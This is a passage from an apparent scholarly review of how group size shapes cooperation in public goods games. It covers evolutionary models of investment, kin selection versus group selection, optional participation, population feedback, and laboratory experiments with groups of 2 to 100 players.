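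If *P*₁₂ is zero or positive, variation in group size can only reduce the scope for branching. If *P*₁₂ is negative, as it always is when a rising benefit multiplies a falling share of spores, variation promotes branching when *P*₂₂ is positive and hinders it when *P*₂₂ is negative. One passage of Brännström and colleagues' classification reverses these last two cases, but their condition and their slime mould example both agree with the signs given here.

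### Branching when payoffs depend on group size

Brännström and colleagues left branching in games whose payoffs depend directly on group size to later work, but their general conditions can be used to check examples. Suppose that in the quadratic game, with the same even mix of groups of 1 and groups of 3, everyone benefits from the group's total investment, as with a lighthouse, instead of from twice its average. The singular investment drops from 0.6 to 0.38 because the average individual now has more partners to rely on. The population also branches there, although the same variation in group size kept it uniform in the earlier version. A mutant that invests one unit more raises the total by one unit in a group of any size, so its marginal benefit falls by 2.8 whether it is alone or with others, while its marginal cost falls by 3.2.

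With a good of this kind, unequal groups can cause a split that groups of a single size would not. If each unit of investment costs the same and all groups have the same size, a population that evolves to a singular investment always stays there. Suppose instead that groups differ in size and the benefit is S-shaped, and that at the singular investment pairs are on the part of the curve that bends upwards while groups of 8 are on the part that bends downwards. With equal numbers of pairs and groups of 8, the population reaches that investment if the upward bend is less than 16 times as strong as the downward one, and it branches there if the upward bend is more than 4 times as strong. Between these values, high investors gain in pairs, where a little more investment raises the benefit a lot, and low investors gain in groups of 8, where the benefit is close to its maximum without them.

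## Simulated populations in which group size changes by itself

The models of unequal groups fix the distribution of sizes in advance, so members' behavior cannot change it. In many real populations, successful groups grow, unsuccessful ones shrink, and individuals may move away or decline to take part. In models that include these processes, investment can persist where it would not in fixed groups of the same average size.

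Killingback, Bieri and Flatt (2006), in *Evolution in group-structured populations can resolve the tragedy of the commons*, simulated the linear game with continuous investment. They began with a single group of 100 that made up the whole population. Investment fell to zero even when the multiplication factor was 110, so that each unit invested returned 1.1 units to the investor.

This happens because selection depends on relative payoffs. If all 100 individuals invest 1 unit each, they each earn 109. If one stops investing, it earns 108.9 and the others earn 107.9. The free rider loses 0.1 but each of the others loses 1.1, so it now earns more than they do and leaves more offspring. This is the extreme case of the small-population effect that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

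### Groups that grow and shrink

Killingback and colleagues then spread 500 individuals over 100 groups, about five in each, and set the factor *r* at 2 or 3. Individuals left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, so groups could grow or shrink while the total population stayed the same. Each individual moved to another group with probability 0.1. Investment rose from low levels and stayed high. If groups had formed at random, a unit invested would have returned only 0.4 or 0.6 on average (*r*/*K*), and investment would have disappeared.

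Their explanation is that a group of free riders produces few offspring and shrinks. Once it has fewer members than the multiplication factor, investing raises the investor's own payoff. With a factor of 3, each unit invested returns 1.5 units to an investor in a pair and 3 to one that is alone. An investor that joins such a group does better than it would by free riding, and its offspring can fill the group again.

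Free riders still earn more than investors in any group that contains both, but investors can do better on average over all groups because they are more often in productive groups. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, appears in the following example, with a factor of 3 and two groups of five in which each investor puts in 1 unit.

| | Investors | Free riders | Each investor earns | Each free rider earns |
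|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Group B | 1 | 4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average over both groups | | | 1.04 | 0.96 |

If each individual's number of offspring is 1 plus its payoff, group A produces 13 offspring and group B produces 7. The share of investors falls from 80 to 74 per cent in group A and from 20 to 9 per cent in group B, but across both groups it rises from 50 to 51 per cent. If the population then returns to ten individuals, group A has 6.5 members on average and group B has 3.5.

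Investors would soon lose this advantage if the groups stayed isolated, because free riders become more common within each group. Small groups help to renew the differences between groups. If half the population invests, two founders chosen at random are of the same type 50 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for five founders. When a group shrinks to one or two individuals and then grows again, its members are therefore often of the same type.

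In the simulations, investment collapsed when dispersal was high. It also collapsed when dispersal was very low but not zero, probably because the most productive groups grow and few of their members leave. Most individuals then end up in groups much larger than the multiplication factor, where free riders spread as they did in the single group of 100.

### The dispute over kin selection

Killingback and colleagues presented their mechanism as an alternative to kin selection, the process by which a costly trait spreads because it benefits relatives likely to carry it too. But the biologist Alan Grafen reanalysed the model in *Detecting kin selection at work using inclusive fitness* (2007) and concluded that kin selection explains its results with considerable quantitative accuracy.

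Grafen distinguished kin selection from inclusive fitness, which is a method of calculation. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* defines an individual's inclusive fitness as its effect on its own reproduction combined with its effects on others, each weighted by relatedness. In Grafen's terms, kin selection occurs only if individuals are similar because of common ancestry, not because they seek out partners of their own type. Individuals in the simulations didn't choose partners, and group members resembled one another because most offspring stayed where their parents lived.

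Van Veelen (2009), in *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, gives a measure of relatedness that works for groups of any size. It is the chance that a random group-mate of an investor also invests, minus the same chance for a group-mate of a free rider. In the two groups above, the first chance is 0.6 and the second is 0.4, so relatedness is 0.2. Writing relatedness as *R*, investing 1 unit in a linear game with groups of *n* pays if

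(*r*/*n* − 1) + *R* × (*n* − 1) × *r*/*n* > 0

The first term is the investor's own gain or loss, and the second is the total gain of its group-mates, weighted by relatedness. In the example, the own loss is 0.4 and the weighted gain is 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48. The difference of 0.08 is exactly the gap between 1.04 and 0.96 in the table. Rearranging the inequality gives

*R* > (*n* − *r*) / (*r*(*n* − 1))

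This is the same threshold that applied earlier to *α*, the weight a public-spirited player gives to the group's payoff. In groups of five, it is 0.17 for a multiplication factor of 3 and 0.375 for a factor of 2.

If every group had exactly five members, a standard calculation gives a relatedness of about 0.46 at a dispersal rate of 0.1, which is above both thresholds, and about 0.06 at a dispersal rate of 0.5, which is below them. These figures are only a rough guide, since group sizes varied in the simulations. That variation also matters because it allows generous groups to grow. If they had to stay at five members, their extra offspring would displace one another, and relatedness alone would not be enough to favour investment.

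Full dispersal separates the two explanations most clearly. If all 500 individuals move to random groups in every generation, about 4 per cent of them still end up alone or in a pair. These groups are smaller than the factor, so an individual gains by investing in them. But the average return on a unit invested is well below 1, because losses in larger groups outweigh these gains. Full dispersal also removes relatedness, because an investor's group-mates are no more likely to invest than anyone else's. The collapse therefore follows from the relatedness condition but not from the existence of small groups.

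The same condition explains the result for the single group of 100. If half of its members invest, an investor has 49 other investors among its 99 group-mates and a free rider has 50, so relatedness is 49/99 − 50/99 = −1/99. With a factor of 110, an investor gains 0.1 directly, and the effect on the others, weighted by relatedness, is −1.1. The total is −1, which matches the amount by which free riders outearned investors.

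Simpson's paradox still correctly describes what happens in the simulations. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, a 2023 review, notes that accounts based on kin selection and on selection between groups make the same predictions when applied to the same model. Killingback and colleagues identified how groups come to differ, but they were wrong to conclude that kinship was unnecessary. In their model, investors stay together because offspring stay with their parents.

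Van Veelen proved that inclusive fitness correctly predicts the direction of selection in linear public goods games, but it can fail when benefits are nonlinear. In a threshold game, for example, selection depends on how often a group has exactly the right number of cooperators. This can differ between two populations with the same relatedness, as it did between Boyd and colleagues' foraging bands with and without clustering. Grafen similarly limited his claim to models in which individuals' effects on one another's offspring numbers are additive.

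Relatedness within a group can depend on how the group recruits. Shen, Rubenstein and Liu (2026), in *The evolution of group size and kin structure in complex societies*, modelled animal groups whose size changes through births, deaths, dispersal and the arrival of outsiders. In the model, when residents control who joins, mainly small, unproductive groups admit unrelated outsiders, so average relatedness rises with group size.

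### Freedom to stay out

Groups can also shrink because individuals decline to take part. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, added abstainers to the linear game. In their model, *n* random individuals are invited to play, and nobody knows who else has been invited. Investors and free riders always accept. Abstainers decline and earn a small fixed income, which is more than members of a group of free riders earn but less than members of a group of investors earn. Anyone who accepts but finds no partner earns the same fixed income.

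Investing, free riding and abstaining follow one another in a cycle. When most individuals invest, free riding does best. When most are free riders, the public good is worth little and abstaining does best. When most abstain, the few who take part end up in small groups, where investing is worthwhile again. As in the simulations of Killingback and colleagues, free riders do better than investors within every mixed group, but investors do better on average over all groups.

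This effect requires small enough groups but not relatedness, because the invitations go to random individuals. When almost everyone abstains, nearly all the groups that form are pairs, in which a unit invested returns *r*/2 to the investor. Investors can therefore overtake free riders only if *r* is above 2. At lower values, abstainers dominate for long periods, with brief bursts of investment in between.

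Hauert and colleagues derived a formula for the payoff gap between free riders and investors that depends only on *r*, *n* and the share of abstainers. With *r* = 3, investors do better than free riders once more than 46 per cent of the population abstains if five individuals are invited to each game, and once more than 76 per cent abstains if ten are invited. At these thresholds, between two and three individuals take part on average. Inviting more people therefore doesn't allow investment to survive in larger groups, because a larger share of them must abstain before investors do better.

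With *r* = 3, five players invited to each game and an income of 1 for abstainers, the shares of the three types circle around a balance point of 27 per cent investors, 27 per cent free riders and 46 per cent abstainers, which are also the average shares over a full cycle. Over the long run, all three types earn 1, the same as they would without a public good. Optional participation thus brings investment back repeatedly without making the population better off. When players interact only with neighbours on a grid, abstainers also let investors survive at much lower values of *r*, though at some of these values the population earned less than it would have if everyone had abstained.

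These results describe an infinite population. In *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups*, Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024) instead simulated populations of 8,192 individuals, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 players invited at a time. The reward in the title is the multiplication factor. Each player compared payoffs with another player chosen at random and tended to copy that player if they had earned more, with some random error. The researchers ran each combination of settings 10,000 times.

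Cycles lasted longest when four players were invited. In pairs, one strategy took over quickly whatever the factor. In groups of four with a factor a little below 3, this took about 25,000 rounds of updating on average. When 8 or 16 players were invited, one strategy took over sooner than with four, but cycles appeared over a wider range of factors. Cycles also lasted longer in larger populations, because chance fluctuations are less likely to wipe out a strategy there.

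Which strategy took over depended on the factor. When eight players were invited, abstainers usually won at factors below about 2, and investors won between about 2 and 2.5. At a factor of about 3, all three strategies were about equally likely to take over. Free riders won at higher factors up to about 8, where the winner changed abruptly to investors. At that point, investing is profitable even if all eight invited players join. A moderate increase in the factor could therefore hurt investors, probably because a more valuable public good attracts more players and so makes groups larger.

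One detail of Stock and colleagues' model favours investors. An investor who is the only participant earns *r* − 1, whereas in the model of Hauert and colleagues such a player earns only what an abstainer does. With an abstainer's income of 1, a lone investor earns more than an abstainer when *r* exceeds 2, which may be why investors so often won just above that value.

Participation and investment can also vary by degree. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2015), in *Unchecked strategy diversification and collapse in continuous voluntary public good games*, gave each individual a probability of joining and an amount to invest, which small mutations could change. They used the same values as above, with *r* = 3, five individuals invited to each game and an income of 1 for abstainers. Joining then gives a higher payoff than abstaining if the other participants invest more than half of the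 maximum, and investing more raises an individual's payoff if individuals join less than 54 per cent of the time.

The population started with nobody joining or investing. While nobody joined, the amount an individual would invest had no consequences, so it drifted at random. Once it passed one half, mutants that sometimes joined did well, and participation rose. Groups then became too large for individuals to gain by investing, investment fell, and individuals began to stay away again. The whole population moved around this cycle together, instead of dividing into three types whose shares rose and fell.

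Eventually the cycles shrank towards the point where both pressures balance. Selection is weak there, and the population spread out into many strategies, with those who invested more tending to join less often. In one run it split into nearly full investors and nearly complete free riders, who coexisted for tens of thousands of steps. When chance removed an important part of this mix, the rest quickly collapsed into a single type and the process began again. The split resembles evolutionary branching, but it came from random drift under weak selection and didn't last.

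### Free riding thins the population

In the models so far, the total population is constant, but a population that produces little may shrink. In *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006) made an individual's birth rate rise with its payoff and with the space available, and kept the death rate constant. Each group has *n* places, each of which may hold an investor, hold a free rider or stay empty. The chance that a place is empty equals the proportion of free space in the environment, so sparse populations form small groups.

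In a crowded population, most places in a group are taken. If *n* is 8 and *r* is 4, each unit invested then returns little more than half a unit to the investor, and free riders spread. As the public good declines, the birth rate falls, so the population thins out and groups shrink. Investing becomes advantageous when more than about 52 per cent of the places are empty. Investors then increase, births recover and groups grow until free riders have the advantage again. This feedback can settle into a stable mixture of the two types.

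Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008) worked out the possible outcomes in detail in *Ecological public goods games*. The table shows them for groups with eight places and a baseline birth rate of 1, which is the birth rate in an empty environment without any public good.

| Outcome | Death rate 1.2 | Death rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors disappear | *r* below 2.37, and the population dies out | *r* below 2.55, and free riders survive alone |
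| Investors and free riders can coexist | *r* from 2.37 to 6.53 | *r* from 2.55 to 7.10 |
| Free riders disappear | *r* above 6.53 | *r* above 7.10 |

If all eight places were always full, investors would disappear at every factor below 8. Here they can survive at less than a third of that value, because free riders shrink the population they depend on. Investors also take over completely at factors below 8, since some places always remain empty.

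At the higher death rate, free riders can't survive without investors, and even a population that could maintain a mixture of the two dies out if it starts with too few individuals or too many free riders. With eight places and a factor of 4, investors alone can survive a death rate of up to 2.7, but they too must start at a high enough density to find partners. Ecologists call this disadvantage of low density an Allee effect.

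Investors and free riders can also coexist in permanent cycles, but only in a very narrow range of factors. In a correction to their 2006 paper, Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli give an example with eight places, no baseline births and a death rate of 0.5. The cycles occur at a factor of 2.76, just below the value of about 2.767 at which the mixture becomes stable. At 2.3 the population dies out. The cycles therefore play a much smaller role here than in the game with abstainers. Hauert (2006), in an online tutorial on the model, doubts that they matter much in biology.

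The feedback needs groups that can shrink below the multiplication factor *r* while still containing at least two members. Hauert points out that this rules out pairs, which always have two members. If *r* is below 2, the population dies out, and if it is above 2, free riders disappear. Larger groups therefore make coexistence possible in this model, even though full groups then need a higher *r* for investing to give the investor a net gain.

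*Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* examines a similar feedback among cells that benefit from a product their neighbours make. In its model, which draws on measurements from cancer cells, small neighbourhoods also favoured cooperators. When the benefit was linear, one type always displaced the other. Coexistence became more likely when neighbourhood size changed with population size.

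### Casual groups

People also form short-lived groups, such as when they walk or shop together. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, modelled individuals who leave their group at a constant rate and stay alone until they join another group or another lone individual. In one version, lone individuals are equally likely to join a group of any size. In another, a group's attraction is proportional to its size, which produces many small groups and a few very large ones.

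The individuals play a volunteer's dilemma in which the volunteers split the cost. Group sizes change much faster than strategies. Unlike in the models of dispersal and population density, they don't depend on whether the members cooperate.

Everyone may end up cooperating in this game. This cannot happen when all groups are the same size and have at least two members, because a single free rider among cooperators always receives the benefit without contributing. An individual who is alone gets nothing unless it cooperates. If lone individuals are common enough, free riders lose more when alone than they save in groups.

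When lone individuals join groups of all sizes equally, the share of cooperators falls towards zero as the mean group size rises, as it does in groups of fixed size. But Fontanari and Santos found that when large groups attract more joiners, full cooperation is stable if the cost is below about 61 per cent of the benefit, however large the mean group becomes.

This result depends on how the model samples group sizes. Fontanari and Santos let each player draw a group size at random from the list of groups, so a group of 100 is no more likely to be drawn than a lone individual. When lone individuals join groups 1,000 times as fast as members leave them, the mean group has about 145 members. About 14 per cent of groups then consist of one individual, but only 0.1 per cent of individuals are alone. In the model's main version, a player is nevertheless alone 14 per cent of the time.

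Fontanari and Santos also calculated when full cooperation is stable if each group is weighted by its number of members, as in Peña's models. The cost, as a fraction of the benefit, must then be below the share of groups with only one member. In the example, this limit drops from 61 to 14 per cent, and it approaches zero as the mean group size increases. This weighting is the appropriate one for people who spend their time in these groups, so casual grouping supports full cooperation mainly where groups are small.

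## Repeated laboratory games with groups of 2 to 100

The models so far follow strategies over many generations. In laboratory public goods games, volunteers usually make the same decision about ten times. Economists cannot observe evolution this way, but they can vary group size and the return on a contribution separately and see how people respond.

In the standard design, players receive tokens at the start of each round and divide them between a private account, which pays only its owner, and a group account, which pays every member. In the experiments of Isaac and colleagues, each player had 50 tokens per round. A token in the private account earned its owner 1 cent. At an MPCR of 0.3, a token in the group account earned every member 0.3 cents. Players knew the group size and the number of rounds, and after each round they saw their own earnings and the group's total contribution.

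A player who cares only about money, and expects the others to be the same, never contributes in this game. A contribution in the last round only costs money, because there are no later rounds for it to influence. Since nobody will contribute in the last round, contributing in the round before is pointless too, and so on back to the first round. In practice, players contribute a good part of their tokens at first and less as the game goes on, so experimenters compare how much groups contribute and how fast contributions decline.

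To separate the effect of group size from the effect of the MPCR, an experimenter needs at least two group sizes and two MPCRs. Groups of 4 and 10 playing at MPCRs of 0.3 and 0.75 give four combinations. Two of these, 4 players at 0.75 and 10 players at 0.3, have the same multiplication factor, *r* = 3, so the experiment also covers the case in which group size changes but *r* stays constant.

### Groups of 4 to 100

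Isaac and Walker used these four combinations in 1988 and concluded that the lower return, rather than the number of players as such, reduced contributions. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, later calculated average contributions from the original data. At an MPCR of 0.75, groups of 4 contributed 50 per cent of their tokens and groups of 10 contributed 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 0.3, the figures were 13 and 29 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Group size did seem to matter when the return was low, but larger groups contributed more, the opposite of what Olson expected. With *r* fixed at 3, contributions fell from 50 per cent in groups of 4 to 29 per cent in groups of 10.

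One objection was that a group of 10 is still small. Larger groups are hard to study because laboratories have few seats and because an MPCR of 0.3 among 100 people means multiplying the pool by 30, which requires large cash payments. Isaac and colleagues avoided both problems by letting economics students log on from campus computers over several days and rewarding most of them with extra course credit. They ran 87 groups with 1,908 places, including six groups of 100. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of tokens, as calculated by Nosenzo and colleagues.

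| MPCR | Year of study | 4 players | 10 players | 40 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1988 | 13 | 29 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 1994 | 18 | 26 | 44 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 1988 | 50 | 46 | – | – |
| 0.75 | 1994 | 43 | 44 | 39 | 38 |

At an MPCR of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no significant difference. The large groups contributed about as much at 0.3 as at 0.75. To test whether the return mattered at all in large groups, Isaac and colleagues ran groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.03. Contributions declined quickly, much as they had in groups of 4 with an MPCR of 0.3, which have the same *r* of 1.2.

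The large-group result is less secure because students who missed a round counted as having contributed nothing. In the later rounds, more than a third of the students in groups of 100 were absent, as were as many as 60 per cent of those in groups of 4 with the low return. Some of the difference in contributions between these groups therefore reflects how many students logged on.

The conversion of earnings into grades may also have encouraged contributions in large groups. Each student received between 0 and 3 points, depending on where their earnings fell between the lowest and highest amounts possible in their type of group. The highest possible amount is much larger when 99 other people might contribute, so each cent earned fewer points. At an MPCR of 0.3, a student who contributed every token in every round gave up about 1.3 points in a group of 4, but only about 0.07 in a group of 100.

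Cash payments avoid this distortion. Isaac and colleagues ran three single-session groups of 40 for money at an MPCR of 0.3, which contributed even more than the groups that played for grades. But one of the three consisted of people who had already played in the other two, and no group of 100 played for money.

Two later studies compared groups of 10 and 100 with the MPCR held at 0.3. For *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) recruited 1,110 people from the general population to play online in groups of 10, 40 or 100. According to their dataset description, efficiency was 6 per cent higher in groups of 40 than in groups of 10, and 10 per cent higher in groups of 100. The difference emerged over successive rounds. The proportion of people who contributed was no higher in larger groups, but contributors gave more.

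Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, found that groups of 100 contributed about as much as groups of 10. Students at a summer camp in Xiamen, China, played the game for money on their own phones or laptops, 633 in person in 2019 and 585 online in 2020. The result held in both sessions, and contributions at both group sizes were similar to those of the groups of 10 in the 1994 experiment.

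Li and colleagues suggest that cash may have made people in large groups less generous than grades did. The grade calculation above supports this suggestion, but the results from the three cash groups of 40 do not. Li and colleagues also estimated that, in the long run, members of large groups were about 8 percentage points more likely than members of small ones to be strong free riders and about 9 points more likely to be altruists, a change in behaviour that averages can hide. At an MPCR of 0.3, then, going from 10 to 100 players raises average contributions modestly at best, and none of these studies found that it lowers them.

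### Pairs and small groups

Most of these experiments started with groups of four, which may already be too many for the kind of cooperation that pairs can sustain. Nosenzo and colleagues tested smaller groups with 364 students in Nottingham. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and after each round players saw what every other member had contributed and earned. At an MPCR of 0.3, they could compare only groups of 4 and 8, because in a group of 2 or 3 the pool would be worth less than the players put in. At 0.75, they compared groups of 2, 3, 4 and 8.

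| MPCR | Group size | Number of groups | First round | Average over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 9 | 40% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 10 | 52% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 18 | 77% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 71% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 18 | 74% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 10 | 77% | 49% |

At the low return, larger groups contributed more from the first round, as in the earlier studies. At the high return, groups of every size began at about the same level, but contributions declined faster in the larger ones. Pairs contributed nearly the same amount until the last round. Contributions did not fall with every increase in group size, since groups of four contributed more than groups of three, though not significantly. The difference between pairs and groups of eight was significant.

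Nosenzo and colleagues think group size has two opposing effects. A contribution benefits more people in a larger group, which encourages people who care about the others to contribute. But larger groups find it harder to sustain cooperation. When the return is low, contributions are also low, so they have more room to rise than to fall. When the return is high, people start out generous, and the difficulty of sustaining cooperation has the larger effect.

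One reason for this difficulty may be that a single persistent free rider discourages everyone else. Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt proposed this "bad apple" explanation in 1972. Suppose one person in five never cooperates. The chance that a random group contains no such person is then 64 per cent for a pair, 41 per cent for a group of four and 17 per cent for a group of eight. People in small groups may also expect their own free riding to have more influence on what others do next. This fits the earlier calculations for reciprocators, in which a player who gives more gets a quicker and stronger response in a pair than in a larger group.

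If large groups do worse because they lose cooperation among familiar partners, size should do less harm when partners keep changing. In Jeffrey Carpenter's 2007 experiment, players joined new random groups in every round. Nosenzo and colleagues calculated that contributions rose from 37 per cent in groups of 5 to 54 per cent in groups of 10 at an MPCR of 0.375, and from 50 to 70 per cent at 0.75. Larger groups contributed more even at the high return, unlike in Nottingham. The evidence is weak because players met one another repeatedly in new groups, so their decisions were not independent, and the whole experiment provided only 13 independent observations.

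### A direct test of Olson's claim

An MPCR of 0.3 is high for a large group. Olson had in mind people whose contributions hardly affect anyone, including themselves. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, tested what they call the Olson hypothesis, that people in a large group will probably fail to provide a good if each contribution returns almost nothing to the contributor. They linked four German laboratories over the internet and showed players live video of all four rooms so they could see that the other participants were real. Unlike in the earlier experiments with 100 players, everyone decided at the same time and played for cash.

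Players received 120 cents in each of ten rounds. In groups of 60 and 100, the MPCR was 0.02 or 0.04, so at the lower value a player who contributed all 120 cents got back 2.4 cents from that contribution. Groups of 8 played with an MPCR of 0.25. Weimann and colleagues ran these small groups both across the linked laboratories and within single ones. Contributions averaged 27 per cent across laboratories and 26 per cent within them, so linking the laboratories seemed to make no difference.

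Large groups contributed between 26 and 39 per cent of their money in the first round and between 11 and 23 per cent over all ten rounds. Weimann and colleagues conclude that the Olson hypothesis is wrong, noting that groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.04 did not contribute significantly less than groups of 8 with an MPCR of 0.25.

The evidence against Olson is weaker than this suggests. By the last round, large groups contributed 3 to 8 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in groups of 8. The comparison also favoured the large groups, because an MPCR of 0.04 among 100 people multiplies the pool by 4, while an MPCR of 0.25 among 8 people multiplies it by 2. Groups of 100 whose pool was also multiplied by 2 contributed 13 per cent on average, half as much as the groups of 8. The evidence does contradict the claim that people in large groups contribute nothing.

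The small groups in the experiment also lacked the advantages Olson expected small groups to have, since their members did not know one another, talk or apply social pressure. Weimann and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous players at computer terminals are a better model of his large groups than of his small ones.

### The salience hypothesis

For a given group size, doubling the MPCR from 0.02 to 0.04 raised contributions by about 9 percentage points. For a given MPCR, going from 60 to 100 players raised them by 2 or 3. Weimann and colleagues explain both effects by how obvious it is to players that everyone gains if everyone contributes. They call this salience and measure it by the distance between the MPCR and 1/*n*, the value at which contributing would bring the group no gain at all:

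distance = MPCR − 1/*n* = (*r* − 1)/*n*

If one player contributes a euro, the group gains *r* − 1 euros, and the distance is this gain divided by the number of members. In a group of 20 with an MPCR of 0.06, the members together receive €1.20 for each euro contributed, a net gain of 20 cents, or 1 cent per member. In a group of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02, they receive €2, a net gain of €1, which is also 1 cent per member. The hypothesis is that contributions rise with this distance, but by less and less as it grows, because the advantage of cooperation eventually becomes plain to everybody.

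Weimann and colleagues formed the hypothesis after their first experiments and ran eight new combinations of group size and MPCR to test it. The table shows all the combinations they played in the linked laboratories, each with eight groups. In total, 5,160 people took part in the two projects.

| Group size | MPCR | *r* | Gain per member from one euro | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
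| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.3 cents | 11% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.7 cents | 10% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 1.0 cents | 12% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1.0 cents | 13% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 1.5 cents | 16% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 2.3 cents | 20% |
| 30 | 0.06 | 1.8 | 2.7 cents | 20% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 3.0 cents | 23% |
| 40 | 0.06 | 2.4 | 3.5 cents | 19% |
| 60 | 0.06 | 3.6 | 4.3 cents | 26% |
| 30 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 8.7 cents | 26% |
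| 40 | 0.12 | 4.8 | 9.5 cents | 31% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 12.5 cents | 27% |

Contributions rise fairly steadily down the table and then level off, as the hypothesis predicts. The two combinations with a gain of 1 cent per member had nearly the same contributions, although one group was five times as large as the other.

Weimann and colleagues compared their distance measure with two others from earlier work. One is *r* itself, which determines how much everyone gains from full cooperation. The other is the smallest share of the group that must contribute for the contributors to break even, which in this game is 1/*r*. The researchers ran twelve sets of regressions on first-round, last-round and average contributions. The distance together with its square fitted the data best in eight sets. The smallest profitable share did best in two, both on individuals' first-round choices.

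The table also shows why *r* comes close. Groups of 20, 30 and 60 with a factor of 1.2 all contributed between 10 and 12 per cent, and groups of 30 and 60 with a factor of 3.6 both contributed 26 per cent. The public-spirited players described at the beginning would behave much like this, because the weight they must place on the group's payoff before they contribute hardly changes with *n* in groups of this size. But at a factor of 2, that weight rises only from 0.43 to 0.49 between 8 and 100 players, while contributions halved. That comparison favours the salience hypothesis, though it rests on a single combination with a small group.

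The measure also accounts for the 1994 results. At an MPCR of 0.3, the distance rises from 0.05 in groups of 4 to 0.29 in groups of 100, and contributions rose too. At an MPCR of 0.75, the distance is already 0.5 in groups of 4, where the effect should have levelled off, and group size made no difference to contributions. But the hypothesis cannot explain why pairs in Nottingham contributed more than groups of eight at an MPCR of 0.75. The distance rises from 0.25 in pairs to 0.625 in groups of eight, so contributions should have increased or stayed the same.

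The fitted curve is unreliable outside the range of the experiment. With the coefficients for average contributions, it peaks at a distance of about 0.09 and reaches zero at about 0.2. Groups of 10 with an MPCR of 0.3 are at a distance of about 0.2, but people in those groups contributed 26 per cent of their tokens in the 1994 experiment. The regressions also include the five combinations that suggested the hypothesis. Weimann and colleagues did not ask players whether they had noticed the advantage of cooperating, so salience remains an interpretation of the payoffs.

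### Strategic uncertainty

Larger groups may also cooperate less because their members are less sure what the others will do. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, isolated this possibility with a game that ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. Players in groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Each of the 142 students played 21 games, with a new group each time, and experienced different group sizes.

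In the basic version, a cooperator earned 14 if all the others cooperated and 6 if none did, while a defector earned 18 and 10 in the same cases. Between these extremes, payoffs rose in proportion to the share of others who cooperated. When a game has no fixed last round, cooperation can be worthwhile for selfish players if they all cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good. Because the four payoffs were the same at every group size, this strategy was equally stable at every size once everyone had adopted it.

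A player who starts cooperating does not know whether the others will too, a risk that Martínez-Martínez and Normann call strategic uncertainty. If each of the others cooperates with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that all *n* − 1 cooperate is *p*ⁿ⁻¹. By Martínez-Martínez and Normann's formula, cooperating is worth the risk in the basic version if *p* is above 0.2 per cent in pairs, 4 per cent in groups of three, 12 per cent in groups of four, 28 per cent in groups of six and 45 per cent in groups of nine. The calculation is essentially the one for strict reciprocators in an evolving population, except that a player's belief replaces the share of reciprocators.

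Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Over the 21 games, pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more, by 29 and 45 percentage points between the first seven games and the last seven, but larger groups did not. Groups of four or more almost never reached full cooperation. Strategic uncertainty predicts that cooperation falls with group size, but according to the formula, players in groups of four need only modest confidence in one another to cooperate. Their failure to reach full cooperation suggests that most people want better odds, or look less far ahead, than the formula assumes.

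This game differs from those in the experiments where larger groups contributed more, so the results may not conflict. In the basic version, a cooperator always gives up 4, and the other members divide 8 among themselves. In terms of the linear game, the MPCR is 2/(*n* + 1), which falls from 0.67 in pairs to 0.2 in groups of nine, while *r* rises only from 1.33 to 1.8. The experiment is therefore closer to the case in which *r* stays the same and each person's return shrinks. In that case, the 1988 and 1994 experiments also found lower contributions in groups of 10 than in groups of 4.

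Martínez-Martínez and Normann also tried two less favourable sets of payoffs, one with a larger loss for a lone cooperator and one with a larger gain for a lone defector. Both reduced cooperation. Group size then had a smaller effect, which was no longer significant with the larger gain for a lone defector, probably because there was less cooperation for larger groups to reduce.

In half of the sessions, players used a slider to choose any degree of cooperation between none and full. Cooperation was much lower than with two options, even though the slider let cautious players start with a small investment and raise it if others followed. Apart from a few pairs, hardly any groups came close to full cooperation. Each additional member lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 5 when the choice was all or nothing. Martínez-Martínez and Normann found that too few players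 were willing to raise their investment first. In models of continuous investment, a population can reach a high level by small steps, but the players who could take such steps here mostly lowered their investment.

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea more directly. In their main game, cooperation succeeded only if all members cooperated. Cooperation fell when only the number of players rose, from two to four. When they also lowered the gain from defecting by just enough to offset the extra uncertainty, cooperation did not change significantly. The theory predicted cooperation once a game was under way better than it predicted first moves.

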